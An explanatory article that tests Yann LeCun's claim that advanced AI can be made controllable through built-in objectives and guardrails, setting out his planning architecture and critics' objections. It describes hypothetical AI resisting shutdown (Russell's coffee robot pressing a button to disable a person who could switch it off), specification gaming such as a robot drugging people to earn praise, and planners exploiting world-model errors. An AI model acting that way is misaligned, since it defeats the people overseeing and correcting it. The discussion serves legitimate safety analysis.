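# Claims that advanced AI will be controllable by design, tested against the record of AI safety failures

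## The three assurances and what they claim

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether people can keep control of machines that outperform them at most kinds of thinking. Some of the best-known researchers regard a loss of control as a serious danger. Others expect engineers to deal with it much as they dealt with the dangers of earlier technologies. The most prominent of these is Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist and professor at New York University. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the leading prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI. In late 2025 he left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist. According to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), his new company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion to develop an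 alternative to the technology behind today's chatbots.

Hinton and Bengio take the risk far more seriously than LeCun does. *Does AI Dream of Domination?* (2025), an essay on Hinton's warnings, separates the warning that people may misuse AI from the warning that AI systems may "go rogue" and pursue goals at odds with human survival. The argument with LeCun is about rogue systems. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has argued with LeCun in public for years, holds that a machine can become dangerous without wanting power, by pursuing a badly chosen goal very well.

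LeCun (2024) wrote in *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of slides for a lecture at Harvard, that machines will eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains. But he called the idea that this would put them beyond our control "preposterously ridiculous" in remarks to the BBC, which Digital Trends relayed and Taylor (2023) also covered in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*.

### Models, training and containment

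A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a neural network trained to predict text. Given a passage, it computes which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next, adds a token, and repeats. A model trained only to predict text can continue a passage but does not reliably answer questions or decline dangerous requests, so developers train it further.

Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts the behaviour of a trained model. For instance, experts might write good answers to common questions, and developers then train the model on those answers. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun points out that nobody can write answers to every possible question, so there is always a long tail of prompts that the training did not cover, where a model that seemed brilliant may produce nonsense.

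In reinforcement learning, the system produces an output or a series of moves and receives a score for the result. The training procedure then adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In chess, the score arrives only at the end of the game, so the procedure has to work backwards to determine which moves deserve credit. People often score the outputs of LLMs, though a computer can check a program or a mathematical proof by itself.

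An agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, usually through software tools. It may run a program, read the error message, change the program and run it again. An agent can delete a file or break into someone else's computer by mistake, so control matters more than it does for a chatbot that only produces text. Developers therefore often run agents in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to keep a program from reaching outside systems.

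A safeguard can thus be part of the system's design, a behavior learned in training, or a restriction imposed from outside. LeCun's position depends on the distinction between these, and much of the argument about him comes from confusing them.

### What "controllable" means

An AI system is controllable if it stays within the limits its operators set and they can correct or stop it. LeCun told the BBC that even a very advanced AI would run in a data centre with an off switch. His point addresses stopping the system, but not what it may do before anyone reaches the switch. The definition does not require the operators' wishes to be good, so a criminal's use of a perfectly controllable system is a problem of misuse.

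The sentence "advanced AI can be controlled" may express any of three claims, which differ greatly in strength. The possibility claim is that some way of building advanced AI would keep it under control, whether or not anyone has found it. The method claim is that somebody knows such a way. The outcome claim is that the advanced systems people build will be under control. Neither of the first two claims implies the next. Even if somebody knows a method, a developer may not know of it, may apply it badly or may decide that it costs too much.

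LeCun has consistently asserted the possibility claim, but on method he is more careful than his reputation suggests. In a July 2025 conversation that appears in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he described an architecture that would be safe "by construction", then added that how to design or train its objectives and guardrails is "not a solved problem", though he didn't call it infeasible. Yet he immediately went on to make a very strong outcome claim, that an AI system is about as likely to do something dangerous to at least some people as the next jetliner you board is to blow up. It's hard to see how an unsolved problem could justify so low an estimate, which makes sense only as a forecast that engineers will solve the problem and that everyone who matters will then use the solution.

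LeCun's critics mostly do not deny that control is possible. In a 2019 Facebook exchange, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Bengio wrote that it was not certain people could handle machines whose goals diverge from human values, but that it seemed reasonable to think they would be able to in future. Russell objected to a particular method, which was to work out the right objective in advance and install it in the machine. He saw no hope of doing this and wanted researchers to build systems that remain uncertain about what people want. Bengio suspected that LeCun and Russell disagreed partly about standards of proof. LeCun might be content with a 99.9% chance of success, and Russell might not, given what could happen in the remaining 0.1% of cases.

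### Architecture, process and choice

LeCun gives three reasons for his confidence, often in the same interview.

The assurance about architecture is that engineers can build an AI system around fixed objectives, including guardrails, so that it cannot produce an action that breaks them. LeCun made this claim in a 2023 interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, where he spoke of hard-wiring the objectives. His 2024 slides set out the design, which he calls objective-driven AI. The system predicts the results of possible actions and picks those that best meet its stated objectives.

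The assurance about process is that AI will become safe gradually, through testing and repair, as aircraft did. LeCun compared AI to turbojets in his BBC remarks of June 2023 and was still making the comparison in 2025.

The assurance about choice is that nobody would build a powerful system they could not control. In the 2019 exchange he said one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguards. By 2023 he was saying "if you realize it's not safe you just don't build it", and in January 2024 he told TIME that nobody would buy an AI with a built-in urge to dominate.

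These are separate claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false. A guardrail architecture might work from the first version, without years of learning from accidents. If it fails, patient engineering might still make LLMs safe by gradually adding trained habits, monitoring and better sandboxes. If neither works and developers know it, the assurance about choice could still hold, because they would stop. The world would then be safe because it had no advanced AI, but people who are told that advanced AI will be controllable expect it to exist and be under control.

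In practice, LeCun combines the assurances. He told the 2025 audience that a safe design comes first and that engineers then have to work out the details within it, so he relies on both the architecture and the engineering process. This makes his position harder to refute with a single counterexample. It also means that a success for one assurance is not evidence for another, so a reader has to check which one each fact supports.

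Another argument usually accompanies the three assurances: intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, made this case with LeCun. *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Zador, 2019) argues that evolution gave animals a survival instinct, and that AI never went through evolution. Orangutans, for example, are clever and mostly solitary, and the females do not seek dominance. The argument addresses one way control might fail, in which a machine wants to rule. In the 2019 exchange, Russell replied with an example that involves no such wish. In a simple mathematical model, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a person might switch it off, and a button disables that person. The robot's best strategy includes pressing the button. LeCun answered that designers would add a term to the objective to prevent this, just as they put brakes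 on cars. So even here he relies on architecture and on the good sense of developers, and the absence of a drive to dominate supports his case less than it first appears to.

Zador shares part of this. The Scientific American article ends with the claim that even in the worst case robots "will remain under our command", and in the exchange he took LeCun's side on safeguards but agreed that aligning machines with human values was not a solved problem. The psychologist Steven Pinker holds two of the assurances. In an extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, published by Popular Science as *We're told to fear robots*, he described AI as a technology like any other, which people develop incrementally and test before they use it. He advised against building a malevolent, all-powerful and tamper-proof computer. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng fits this group only loosely. In *Ng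 and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, a discussion of a proposal to halt work on the most powerful models, he said that more effort on safety seemed more constructive than a blanket pause, and LeCun agreed. That fits the assurance about process, but preferring safety work to a pause does not amount to predicting that the work will succeed.

### LeCun's split verdict

LeCun writes in his Harvard slides that LLMs "are not controllable" and cannot be fixed without a major redesign. He also lists, among his requirements for future systems, that they be controllable and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning". According to a transcript in *AMI not AGI?*, he repeated the phrase in Paris in February 2025 and added that LLMs get their safety through fine-tuning.

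The slides support the verdict on LLMs with a short calculation. If *e* is the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, then an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as *n* grows. When *e* is one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer is correct about 37% of the time, and a 5,000-token answer less than 1% of the time. But the formula assumes that every token carries the same independent risk and that errors are never repaired, so it does not describe a model that can correct its own errors. It also covers only correctness, and a system that often gives wrong answers can still stay within its limits and stop when told.

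He has two better arguments. The first is that fine-tuning leaves a long tail of prompts uncovered. The second, made in 2025, is that an LLM's only objective comes from the prompt, which is a very weak specification because what the model does with it depends entirely on its training. If that is right, operators can influence an LLM but can't guarantee how it will behave.

Together, the two halves of the verdict make a conditional claim, that advanced AI will be controllable if developers build it as LeCun proposes. Much of what he says in public is unconditional. He told TIME in January 2024 that AI systems "will be subservient to us", and in *Learning Abstractions* he expects people to remain the boss of AI research assistants more able than themselves. To reach the unconditional claim, he must also assume that advanced AI will have the architecture he recommends, with guardrails that work.

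LeCun argues for part of that premise. He holds that LLMs cannot reach human-level intelligence, so whatever does reach it will be something else. But a company could still build a planning system of the kind he describes and leave the guardrails weak, or an LLM could turn out to be a large part of the system that reaches human-level intelligence. LeCun himself expects future systems to keep using LLMs to turn thoughts into language. His unconditional claim therefore also needs the assurance about choice and, unlike the conditional claim, depends on how companies behave.

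### What could count as evidence

The record of failures bears very differently on the two readings. A jailbreak, an input that makes a model do what its safeguards were meant to prevent, is roughly what LeCun predicted when he called LLMs uncontrollable. The same is true of incidents with LLM agents, though LeCun also blames those of 2026 on badly built sandboxes, as *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026) reported. But a sandbox restricts a system from the outside, so a better one would not make the system itself controllable by design.

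The most direct test of the assurance about architecture would be to build objective-driven systems and see whether their guardrails hold under pressure. Little of this has been done so far. V-JEPA 2, a 2025 system based on the approach LeCun favours, planned movements for robot arms in two laboratories to pick up objects and put them down elsewhere. This shows that planning with a learned model of the world can work on simple physical tasks, but it provides almost no evidence about guardrails against serious harm. Indirect evidence comes from specification gaming, in which a system meets its stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. These cases are more relevant here than jailbreaks, because a system that only pursues stated objectives is vulnerable to errors in stating them.

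Testing the assurance about process requires evidence over time of whether failures become rarer and milder as systems grow more capable, and whether developers find serious faults while they can still undo the damage. Testimony about working practice also helps. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI, left in 2026 and argued that AI laboratories work with far less redundancy and rigour than nuclear engineering or aviation. His testimony is evidence against the idea that laboratories already work as the aircraft comparison describes, though one insider's account cannot settle whether their practices will improve.

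The assurance about choice can be tested by whether companies release, restrict, pause or abandon a system when they learn that it oversteps its limits. By LeCun's own account, the industry, including Meta, has built and sold uncontrollable systems for years, which is an awkward first case for the assurance. He can answer, as he said in 2025, that the harm a chatbot can do is tiny. The assurance then narrows to the claim that nobody would build an uncontrollable system once such systems are dangerous, which is reassuring only if developers can tell when that point has come.

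Capability forecasts are relevant to the missing premise. If LLM-based agents become able to do what LeCun said only other designs could do, his conditional claim may still be true, but it will not apply to the advanced AI that people have.

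## How an AI system built around objectives and guardrails would work

LeCun's design is a proposal, and researchers have so far built only parts of it. LeCun called *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) a position paper and wrote that others had already formulated almost all of its ideas. His contribution was combining them. The 2024 Harvard slides give a simpler version that separates the task from the guardrail objectives, which are fixed cost terms meant to keep every plan within safe limits.

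### The modules

The design has six modules. The perception module turns sensor signals into an estimate of the current state of the world. This estimate is a representation, a set of numbers that includes only what matters for the task. A delivery robot, for example, needs the positions of walls, people and parcels but can ignore the pattern on the carpet. The world model takes a state and a possible action and predicts the state that would follow. LeCun compares it to a simulator and thinks that designing and training it may be the main obstacle to real progress in AI over the coming decades.

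The actor proposes sequences of actions and sends the chosen ones to the motors. A short-term memory stores past, current and predicted states along with their costs. The configurator sets up the other modules for each task, for instance by tuning perception to the relevant objects.

The cost module gives each state a single number, which LeCun calls energy and explains as the machine's level of discomfort, so lower is better. It is the sum of an intrinsic cost and the output of a critic. Designers write the intrinsic cost, and it stays fixed. LeCun's examples of what would raise it for a robot include excessive force on its body, dangerous heat, low energy reserves and the pain of nearby humans.

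The critic is a trainable network that predicts future intrinsic cost. For example, a robot with a quarter of its battery left may be in trouble in an hour, which may be beyond the period the planner covers. To train the critic, the system retrieves an old state from memory, along with the intrinsic cost recorded some time after that state. It then adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between that cost and the critic's prediction.

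LeCun wants the intrinsic cost protected from learning and outside modification, because otherwise the machine could drift towards bad behaviour. The critic can't have the same protection, because it has to learn. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), which restates the design, compares changes in the critic to the influence of culture, norms and other people. So even if the intrinsic cost stays fixed, part of what drives the machine's choices can still change.

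### How the system chooses a plan

The system plans in a loop. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the states that would follow, and the cost module adds up the costs of those states. The actor then changes the sequence to lower the total, and the process repeats. Once the total is low enough, the system carries out the first action or the first few, takes a new sensor reading and starts planning again.

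LeCun wants every module to be differentiable, which would let the system calculate how a small change in each action would change the final cost. The actor can then adjust all the actions to lower that cost. Where the actions are separate choices, such as left or right, the system can use a search method instead.

Suppose a plan has *n* steps and the world model predicts the states *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on up to *s*ₙ. The system chooses the sequence of actions that makes this quantity as small as possible:

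*K*(*s*ₙ) + *w* × (*G*(*s*₁) + *G*(*s*₂) + … + *G*(*s*ₙ))

*K* is the task cost, which measures how far the final state is from the goal. *G* is the guardrail cost of a state, and *w* is the weight that the designers or the configurator gives it. If there are several guardrails, each has its own *G* and *w*. The formula combines two of LeCun's texts. The task cost on the final state and the guardrail costs on every predicted state come from a diagram in his slides. The weights come from his 2022 paper, where the intrinsic cost is a weighted sum of separate terms.

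The guardrail has to cover every state because harm can happen before the final one. If it covered only the final state, a robot could run somebody over on the way and still satisfy the formula by delivering the parcel safely and on time.

LeCun writes in the slides that this procedure is "identical to" model predictive control. In that method, a controller predicts several steps ahead, finds the best plan, carries out only the beginning of it, measures the result and plans again. He traces the use of such models in control engineering to the 1950s, so the planning loop is old and well understood. Replanning also limits the damage from a wrong prediction. If the robot misjudges the speed of a trolley, it observes the trolley again a moment later, though by then it has already taken one step based on the wrong estimate.

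"Identical" is a little strong. LeCun is more careful in the 2022 paper, where he notes that his system, unlike a classical controller, learns its world model and its cost function, though the intrinsic part of the cost stays fixed. An engineer who has written down the equations of a heating plant knows what the controller assumes about the plant, but has to test a learned world model to find out what it assumes.

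### A delivery robot, and the difference between a penalty and a constraint

A delivery robot, for example, might have two plans. Plan A takes the long way round an office building and never comes near anyone. Its task cost is 10 because the parcel arrives late, and its guardrail cost is 0. Plan B cuts through a busy corridor. Its task cost is only 4, but its guardrail cost is 0.5 because the robot passes close to people.

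With a guardrail weight of 10, plan A scores 10 and plan B scores 4 + 10 × 0.5 = 9, so the robot goes through the corridor. With a weight of 20, plan B scores 14 and the robot takes the long way. The two plans tie at a weight of 12.

In both cases the guardrail is a penalty that raises the total cost of unsafe plans, and a low enough task cost can offset it. A constraint instead removes every plan that breaks the rule before the system compares costs. If the rule is that the guardrail cost must be 0, plan B is ruled out, even if its task cost is 0.

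Choosing a very large weight has the same effect for plans A and B. But if a plan C also had a task cost of 4 and broke the guardrail by only 0.01, the robot would choose it at any weight below 600. Preventing a smaller violation would take an even larger weight, so the designer has to know in advance how much the robot could gain by breaking the rule slightly.

If people surround the robot, every available plan may break the rule, including standing still in front of a fire exit. A planner that treats the rule as a penalty picks the least bad plan, but one that treats it as a hard constraint has no permitted plan, so the designers must decide beforehand what the robot does in that case.

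LeCun's equations treat constraints as penalties. In the 2022 paper, every term of the intrinsic cost goes into a weighted sum, and the system minimises the total. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* lists violating "hard-coded behavioral constraints" as one source of discomfort, alongside damage to the machine. On this account, breaking a constraint raises the total but remains possible.

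LeCun's looser descriptions make the guardrails sound like a constraint. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* quotes his LinkedIn post of August 2025, in which he wrote that such systems could act only towards objectives people give them, "subject to guardrails". His company, AMI Labs, similarly describes systems that plan actions to accomplish a task "subject to safety guardrails". In mathematical optimisation, "subject to" introduces a constraint, though LeCun and his colleagues may mean it in the everyday sense.

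A builder could add hard constraints without abandoning the architecture by making a guardrail's cost jump to infinity when the robot breaks the rule. The actor would have no gradual slope to follow at that jump, but LeCun already allows for other search methods where the cost is discontinuous. His written proposal doesn't include these hard constraints, though, and the claim that a system *cannot* take an unsafe action fits only a design that has them.

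In the 2022 paper, the terms of the intrinsic cost are immutable, but the configurator can change their weights so that the machine can focus on different subgoals at different times. If the configurator lowered the robot's guardrail weight from 20 to 10 for an urgent delivery, the robot would switch from plan A to plan B, even though the guardrail term itself had not changed. LeCun may intend safety terms to have fixed weights. The slides call guardrails "immutable objective terms that ensure safety", which could cover the weights too, but he doesn't say so explicitly there.

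### Uncertain predictions and longer plans

So far the robot has known what each plan would lead to. In practice a door may open or a person may step backwards, so LeCun wants the world model to represent several plausible futures using latent variables, which are extra inputs that stand for whatever the system cannot observe. Each setting of these variables gives a different prediction. The planner can score each plan by its average cost over the predictions or by the cost of the worst one.

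The choice can reverse the result. Suppose plan B's guardrail cost of 0.5 is an average. In 19 cases out of 20 nobody steps out and the cost is 0, and in the remaining case somebody does and the cost is 10. With a weight of 10, planning for the average gives plan B its earlier score of 9, so plan B beats plan A. Planning for the worst case gives plan B a score of 4 + 10 × 10 = 104, so the robot chooses plan A and takes the long way round.

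Worst-case planning thus gives a penalty some of the strictness of a constraint. But it considers only the futures that the world model generates, and if the model generates too many unlikely ones, almost any movement looks too dangerous, so somebody has to decide which possibilities count as plausible.

No system can plan a long task one muscle movement at a time, so LeCun proposes hierarchical planning. His slides give the example of a journey from his office at New York University to Paris. The top level minimises the distance to Paris and predicts that getting to the airport is a useful intermediate step. Getting to the airport becomes the goal of the level below, which works out how to reach the street and find a taxi. Lower levels deal with obstacles and traffic.

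LeCun puts guardrails at every level, which makes sense because higher levels drop detail in order to predict further ahead, as he and Manyika discuss in their 2026 conversation. A guardrail against hitting pedestrians is useless at a level that represents only cities and airports. A level that represents pedestrians predicts only seconds ahead, so it can't be used to assess whether the whole trip is harmful. Each level therefore needs rules written in terms of what it represents, so a designer has to write more than one version of "do no harm".

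### How this differs from training a language model to behave

When developers fine-tune an LLM to refuse dangerous requests, it learns a tendency to refuse. Fine-tuning does not add a separate part that contains the rule and checks each answer against it, and the user's instructions enter through the same stream of text as everything else. This is one reason jailbreaks are possible.

In LeCun's system, a user can change the task but not the guardrails. Suppose the delivery robot meets a child on a scooter, and its training data included nothing similar. The robot doesn't need an example of the correct response. If the world model predicts that the current plan will bring the robot too close to the child, the guardrail cost rises and the planner looks for another plan. This assumes that the perception module and the world model, both learned, handle the unfamiliar situation correctly. The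 critics object to assumptions like these, and the title of one essay, *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, sums up their conclusion.

LeCun preferred objectives before he made his argument about chatbots. In the 2022 paper he lists four ways to specify what a machine does. Designers can program a response to each condition, write an objective, train the machine to copy an expert, or have it infer an objective from what experts do. He thinks an objective is easier to engineer than a response to every condition, and more robust because the machine can adapt when conditions change. Fine-tuning an LLM on expert answers is close to training a machine to copy an expert.

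The two kinds of system are less distinct than they were. Some systems built on LLMs now generate many candidate answers, and a separate network rates them and picks the best. LeCun accepts that this is a search, but he calls it a very primitive one and wants the search to happen among abstract representations, where a plan can describe more than words. A developer could already add a fixed safety score to the rating step, which would be a kind of guardrail applied to the LLM from outside.

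LeCun's own design also relies partly on trained behaviour. Planning is slow, so the 2022 paper includes a fast mode, in which a policy module goes straight from the current state to an action. Developers train this module to imitate the slow mode's plans. In the fast mode the system acts without using the world model or the cost, so the guardrails influence the action only through past training, which is the kind of safety LeCun criticises in LLMs. A builder could avoid this by planning every action, which would give up the fast mode's speed advantage, or by checking each fast action against the guardrails before it reaches the motors, which would give up some of it.

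### The guardrails LeCun has named

In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that AI systems would need something like maternal instincts towards people. LeCun answered on LinkedIn that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of objective-driven AI. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, LeCun named subservience to humans and empathy as the main guardrails, along with many simple rules, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm around when people are nearby, especially while holding a kitchen knife. Crest Africa quoted the first guardrail as "submission to humans".

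He compares these guardrails to animal instincts. In the same post, he suggests that the human urge to protect small, helpless animals of other species might be a side effect of our drive to look after our own young. This example is benign, but if he is right, a built-in drive can produce behaviour well outside the purpose it evolved for.

An engineer can start writing the guardrail about the knife with measurable quantities, such as the arm's speed and its distance from the nearest person. A guardrail requiring submission to humans has no such starting point. Designers would have to settle which humans the machine obeys, what happens when they disagree, and whether an order from its owner outranks a plea from a stranger. Empathy requires the machine to recognise how people feel and weigh one person's distress against another's.

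Nothing in the planning formula gives a machine a reason to accept correction. The delivery robot, like Russell's coffee robot, would have a reason to resist being switched off, since that would raise its task cost. LeCun therefore needs either a guardrail that penalizes resistance or a switch that the machine cannot affect. "Submission to humans" appears to be his name for such a guardrail, so the design relies heavily on a vague term.

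LeCun expects people to write guardrails in roughly the way they write laws. In the slides, he answers the question of how to make AI systems pursue what people want by saying that we are already familiar with designing objectives for "human and superhuman entities" and call this law making. The superhuman entities are presumably organisations such as companies, which can do things no individual can. He also expects trial and error and sandbox testing.

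The comparison fits the penalty version of his design better than the constraint version. A law against dumping waste punishes dumping with a fine but does not make it impossible, and a company may work out that paying the fine is cheaper than obeying. Legislators respond by raising the fine or closing the loophole, usually after somebody has exploited it. Engineers could do the same between versions of a machine, so long as the first failures are small enough to learn from. But the 2022 paper rules out changing the intrinsic cost while a machine is running, even from outside, which makes a badly drafted guardrail harder to repair than a badly drafted law.

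LeCun also wants developers to share their guardrails. He imagines open platforms with common safety objectives, and linguistic and cultural groups would then fine-tune these platforms to suit their own interests. Groups that disagree about much else would have to accept the common objectives.

### What exists in late 2026

Researchers have made the most progress on the world model. LeCun's preferred method is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which has an encoder and a predictor. The encoder turns an image or video into a representation, and the predictor uses the representation of one part to predict the representation of another. For example, the training procedure hides part of a video, and the network predicts an abstract representation of the missing part instead of its pixels. LeCun considers predicting each pixel hopeless because most of the detail in a video is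 unpredictable.

In this kind of training, the network can easily make perfect predictions without learning anything if the encoder ignores its input and always produces the same numbers. Researchers call this collapse. One remedy in the slides is to reward representations that carry a lot of information about the input, as well as low prediction error.

In March 2024, LeCun presented I-JEPA, for images, and V-JEPA, for video. The results in his slides were for recognition tasks, such as identifying the object in a photograph or the action in a clip. They show that the representations are useful, but a system that can recognise an action may still be unable to plan one. Hierarchical planning was still limited to toy problems. V-JEPA 2 later went a step further by using a JEPA world model to guide the movements of real robot arms.

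Testing the guardrail term in the formula would need a different set-up. Researchers would have to give a robot a choice between a fast plan that breaks a rule and a slow plan that follows it. They would then count the violations as they varied the term's weight, the time saved by breaking the rule, and the quality of the predictions. They would also want to include situations that were not in the world model's training data.

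LeCun's 2024 slides list unsolved problems that include planning under uncertainty, learning cost modules, and planning with inaccurate world models. On the last of these, he mentions the need to prevent bad plans in parts of the space that the model represents poorly. Such a plan can receive a low cost because the model mispredicts its outcome. The guardrail then evaluates a predicted state that looks harmless, so it doesn't block the plan.

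LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is now the main attempt to develop the programme. Observer reported that its first funding round, in March 2026, valued it at $3.5 billion and was the largest of its kind in European history. Its investors include Nvidia, Jeff Bezos and Eric Schmidt. LeCun is executive chairman, and Alex LeBrun, a former engineering head at Meta's AI research laboratory, runs the company. AMI Labs says it aims to build systems that understand the real world, have persistent memory, can reason and plan, and are controllable and safe. It intends to work in fields where reliability matters, such as industrial process control, robotics and health care.

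Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence* (2026) reported that LeCun still presented JEPA as a route beyond LLMs at Sciences Po in Paris on 16 September 2026. He expects the work to take time, and told an audience in June that it was "not going to happen next year". Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says co-founder Michael Rabbat confirmed that AMI Labs is still researching and building, with no product plans or release dates disclosed.

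## What has to be true for built-in guardrails to hold

LeCun made his strongest claim for guardrails in February 2026, after Bengio told a summit in Delhi that AI systems should make predictions without having any goal. LeCun disagreed completely, replying that AI systems should be able to do nothing except fulfil the goals people give them, and that by construction such a system "*must* abide by the safety guardrail constraints". The blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces his reply. That October in Seoul, he said that better architecture and safety engineering could control the risks of AI agents, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026).

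For the argument to work, five premises have to be true:

1. People can write the limits down as costs.
2. The system's perception and world model correctly predict which plans would break a limit.
3. The planner never trades a guardrail away for progress on its task.
4. The guardrails stay fixed while the critic and the configurator learn.
5. A system with these limits is still useful enough to be the one people build.

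If any of the first four premises fails, the system could do something its designers meant to rule out. If only the fifth fails, the guardrails may work perfectly in a system that hardly anyone uses. If each premise has a 90% chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is only about 59%.

### Writing the limits down

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, argued in detail against the first premise in his 2023 essay *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He points out that LeCun's 2022 paper describes the intrinsic cost in a few sentences and gives no code for it. His main claim is that nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that gives strong reason to expect a system to be both controllable and capable of, say, human-level scientific research. The capability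 requirement matters because a machine that can't do much is easy to control.

LeCun suggests giving the robot cost terms for its own needs, such as keeping its battery charged. Byrnes argues that the battery term would give the robot a reason to make sure people can't refuse to recharge it, and that the terms for pain and curiosity would create similar incentives. LeCun could delete all three, but Byrnes thinks curiosity may be essential for the system to work at all. He also argues that an ordinary goal, such as designing a better solar cell, has the same effect, because the machine can't work on it while switched off.

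LeCun's paper suggests making a robot kind by assigning a low cost when it perceives joy in nearby humans or receives praise from them. Byrnes guesses that engineers would build this by having people watch video from the robot and score each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is happy or in pain. The engineers would then train a network to predict those scores, freeze it and place it inside the intrinsic cost. But a robot could earn a nearly perfect score by keeping people strapped to beds and so heavily drugged that they praised it all day. Byrnes sees no strong reason in the proposal to think a robot wouldn't do this, though he doesn't say it certainly would.

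A commenter objected that the cost module would read the world model's representations, not raw video. Byrnes accepted that this might make the scoring network more reliable in unfamiliar scenes, but people would then have to label internal states they may not be able to interpret. For example, if somebody feels physically well but is in distress, the right label depends on whether the representation describes their physical state or their emotional state.

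The best reply to Byrnes is that human brains already do something like this. People have innate drives, and many people are kind, so some set of drives must be able to produce kindness. Byrnes often makes this argument himself but doesn't consider it conclusive. For all he knows, those drives produce kindness only in somebody who grows up with a human body, in a human community and at human speed.

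His argument is also much weaker against narrow limits, such as a penalty for moving a robot's arm too fast, because these don't require a theory of kindness. Nobody has an accepted method for building in submission to humans or empathy, so his argument applies fully to them.

In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun answered the general worry by comparing guardrails with laws. He argued that machines should be easier to govern than people because engineers can change a machine's objective directly, whereas a law can only influence a person from outside, through the threat of punishment. This is a real advantage, and it also means that a guardrail, unlike a speed limit, doesn't depend on anyone catching violations.

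Laws work partly because courts interpret them. A ban on reckless driving is useful even though no legislator has listed every reckless act, because a judge can decide later whether the word fits the case. A cost function, by contrast, gives a number to every predicted state, including states its designers never imagined, and the planner acts on that number immediately, with no judge to review it.

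Penalties can restrain people as well as deter them. A court can imprison a dangerous offender or take away a driver's licence, which limits the harm while legislators fix the law. For similar protection from a machine, designers need a way to stop it that doesn't depend on the faulty guardrail.

The largest difference is that laws rely on people's shared understanding. Most people would not poison a neighbour even if a drafting error made it legal. Legislators can leave a lot unsaid because their readers already know roughly what harm is and mostly don't want to cause it. A planner has only its cost functions, so if the guardrails fail to penalize a harmful plan, nothing else stops the planner from choosing it.

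LeCun admitted that the legal method sometimes fails with corporations and governments, and called this "a considerably more immediate existential threat than AI". In the same exchange, Bengio hoped that a machine's learned values would handle unforeseen cases better than hard rules. He also suggested fining companies that harm the common good without breaking an explicit law. Learned values might close some of the gaps in a list of rules, but using them would mean relying on something like Byrnes's scoring network, which can also make mistakes.

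### Why a planner finds its model's mistakes

Even a perfectly written guardrail can be applied only to the future that the world model predicts. A plan's predicted score is its true score plus an error, and the planner chooses the plan with the best predicted score. That plan may score best because it is good or because the error makes it look good. As the planner compares more plans, the largest errors in a plan's favor grow.

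Suppose a planner considers 1,000,000 plans, half of them dangerous, and picks whichever takes the least time and effort among those that pass a guardrail check. If the check misses only 1 dangerous plan in 1,000, 500 dangerous plans will pass. If dangerous plans took as much time and effort as safe ones, the planner would pick a dangerous one only about one time in 1,000. But dangerous plans often save time or effort, as when a delivery robot cuts through a crowded corridor, so the planner is likely to pick them more often than that.

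Suppose the 1,000 plans the system ranks highest are all dangerous, and the check catches each one with 99.9% probability. The chance that it catches all of them is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, so the system chooses a dangerous plan at least 63% of the time. If a longer search finds 10,000 such plans, the chance of catching them all falls below 1 in 20,000. Real misses tend to cluster, so the exact figures would differ, but a low average error rate doesn't guarantee that the system will choose a safe plan.

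*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-authored, demonstrates the underlying problem. The paper studies planners that follow the slope of the predicted cost, as LeCun's differentiable modules allow. On 50 unseen routes through a simulated maze, the predicted distance to the goal fell during planning, but the true distance did not, because the planner had found actions that worked only in the model. A slower planner, which tries many sequences of actions and keeps the best, showed almost no gap between predicted and true distance.

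That slower method was less robust than it looked. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested it on several published world models, including one LeCun helped develop. Their planner tried 300 sequences of actions, sampled new ones close to the best 30, and repeated this for 30 rounds. After every round, they carried out the current plan in a simulator to see whether it worked.

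In one task, an agent had to pass through a door between two rooms. The plan succeeded on 56% of problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. At round 10, about 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidate plans carried over to their true costs. By round 20 only 44% did, so the planner was choosing mostly on the model's errors.

Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan from the same search had solved. In the other six, that share was at most 8%. The maze task was among those with no such failures, which fits the earlier result. Whether a planner exploits its model evidently depends a good deal on the task.

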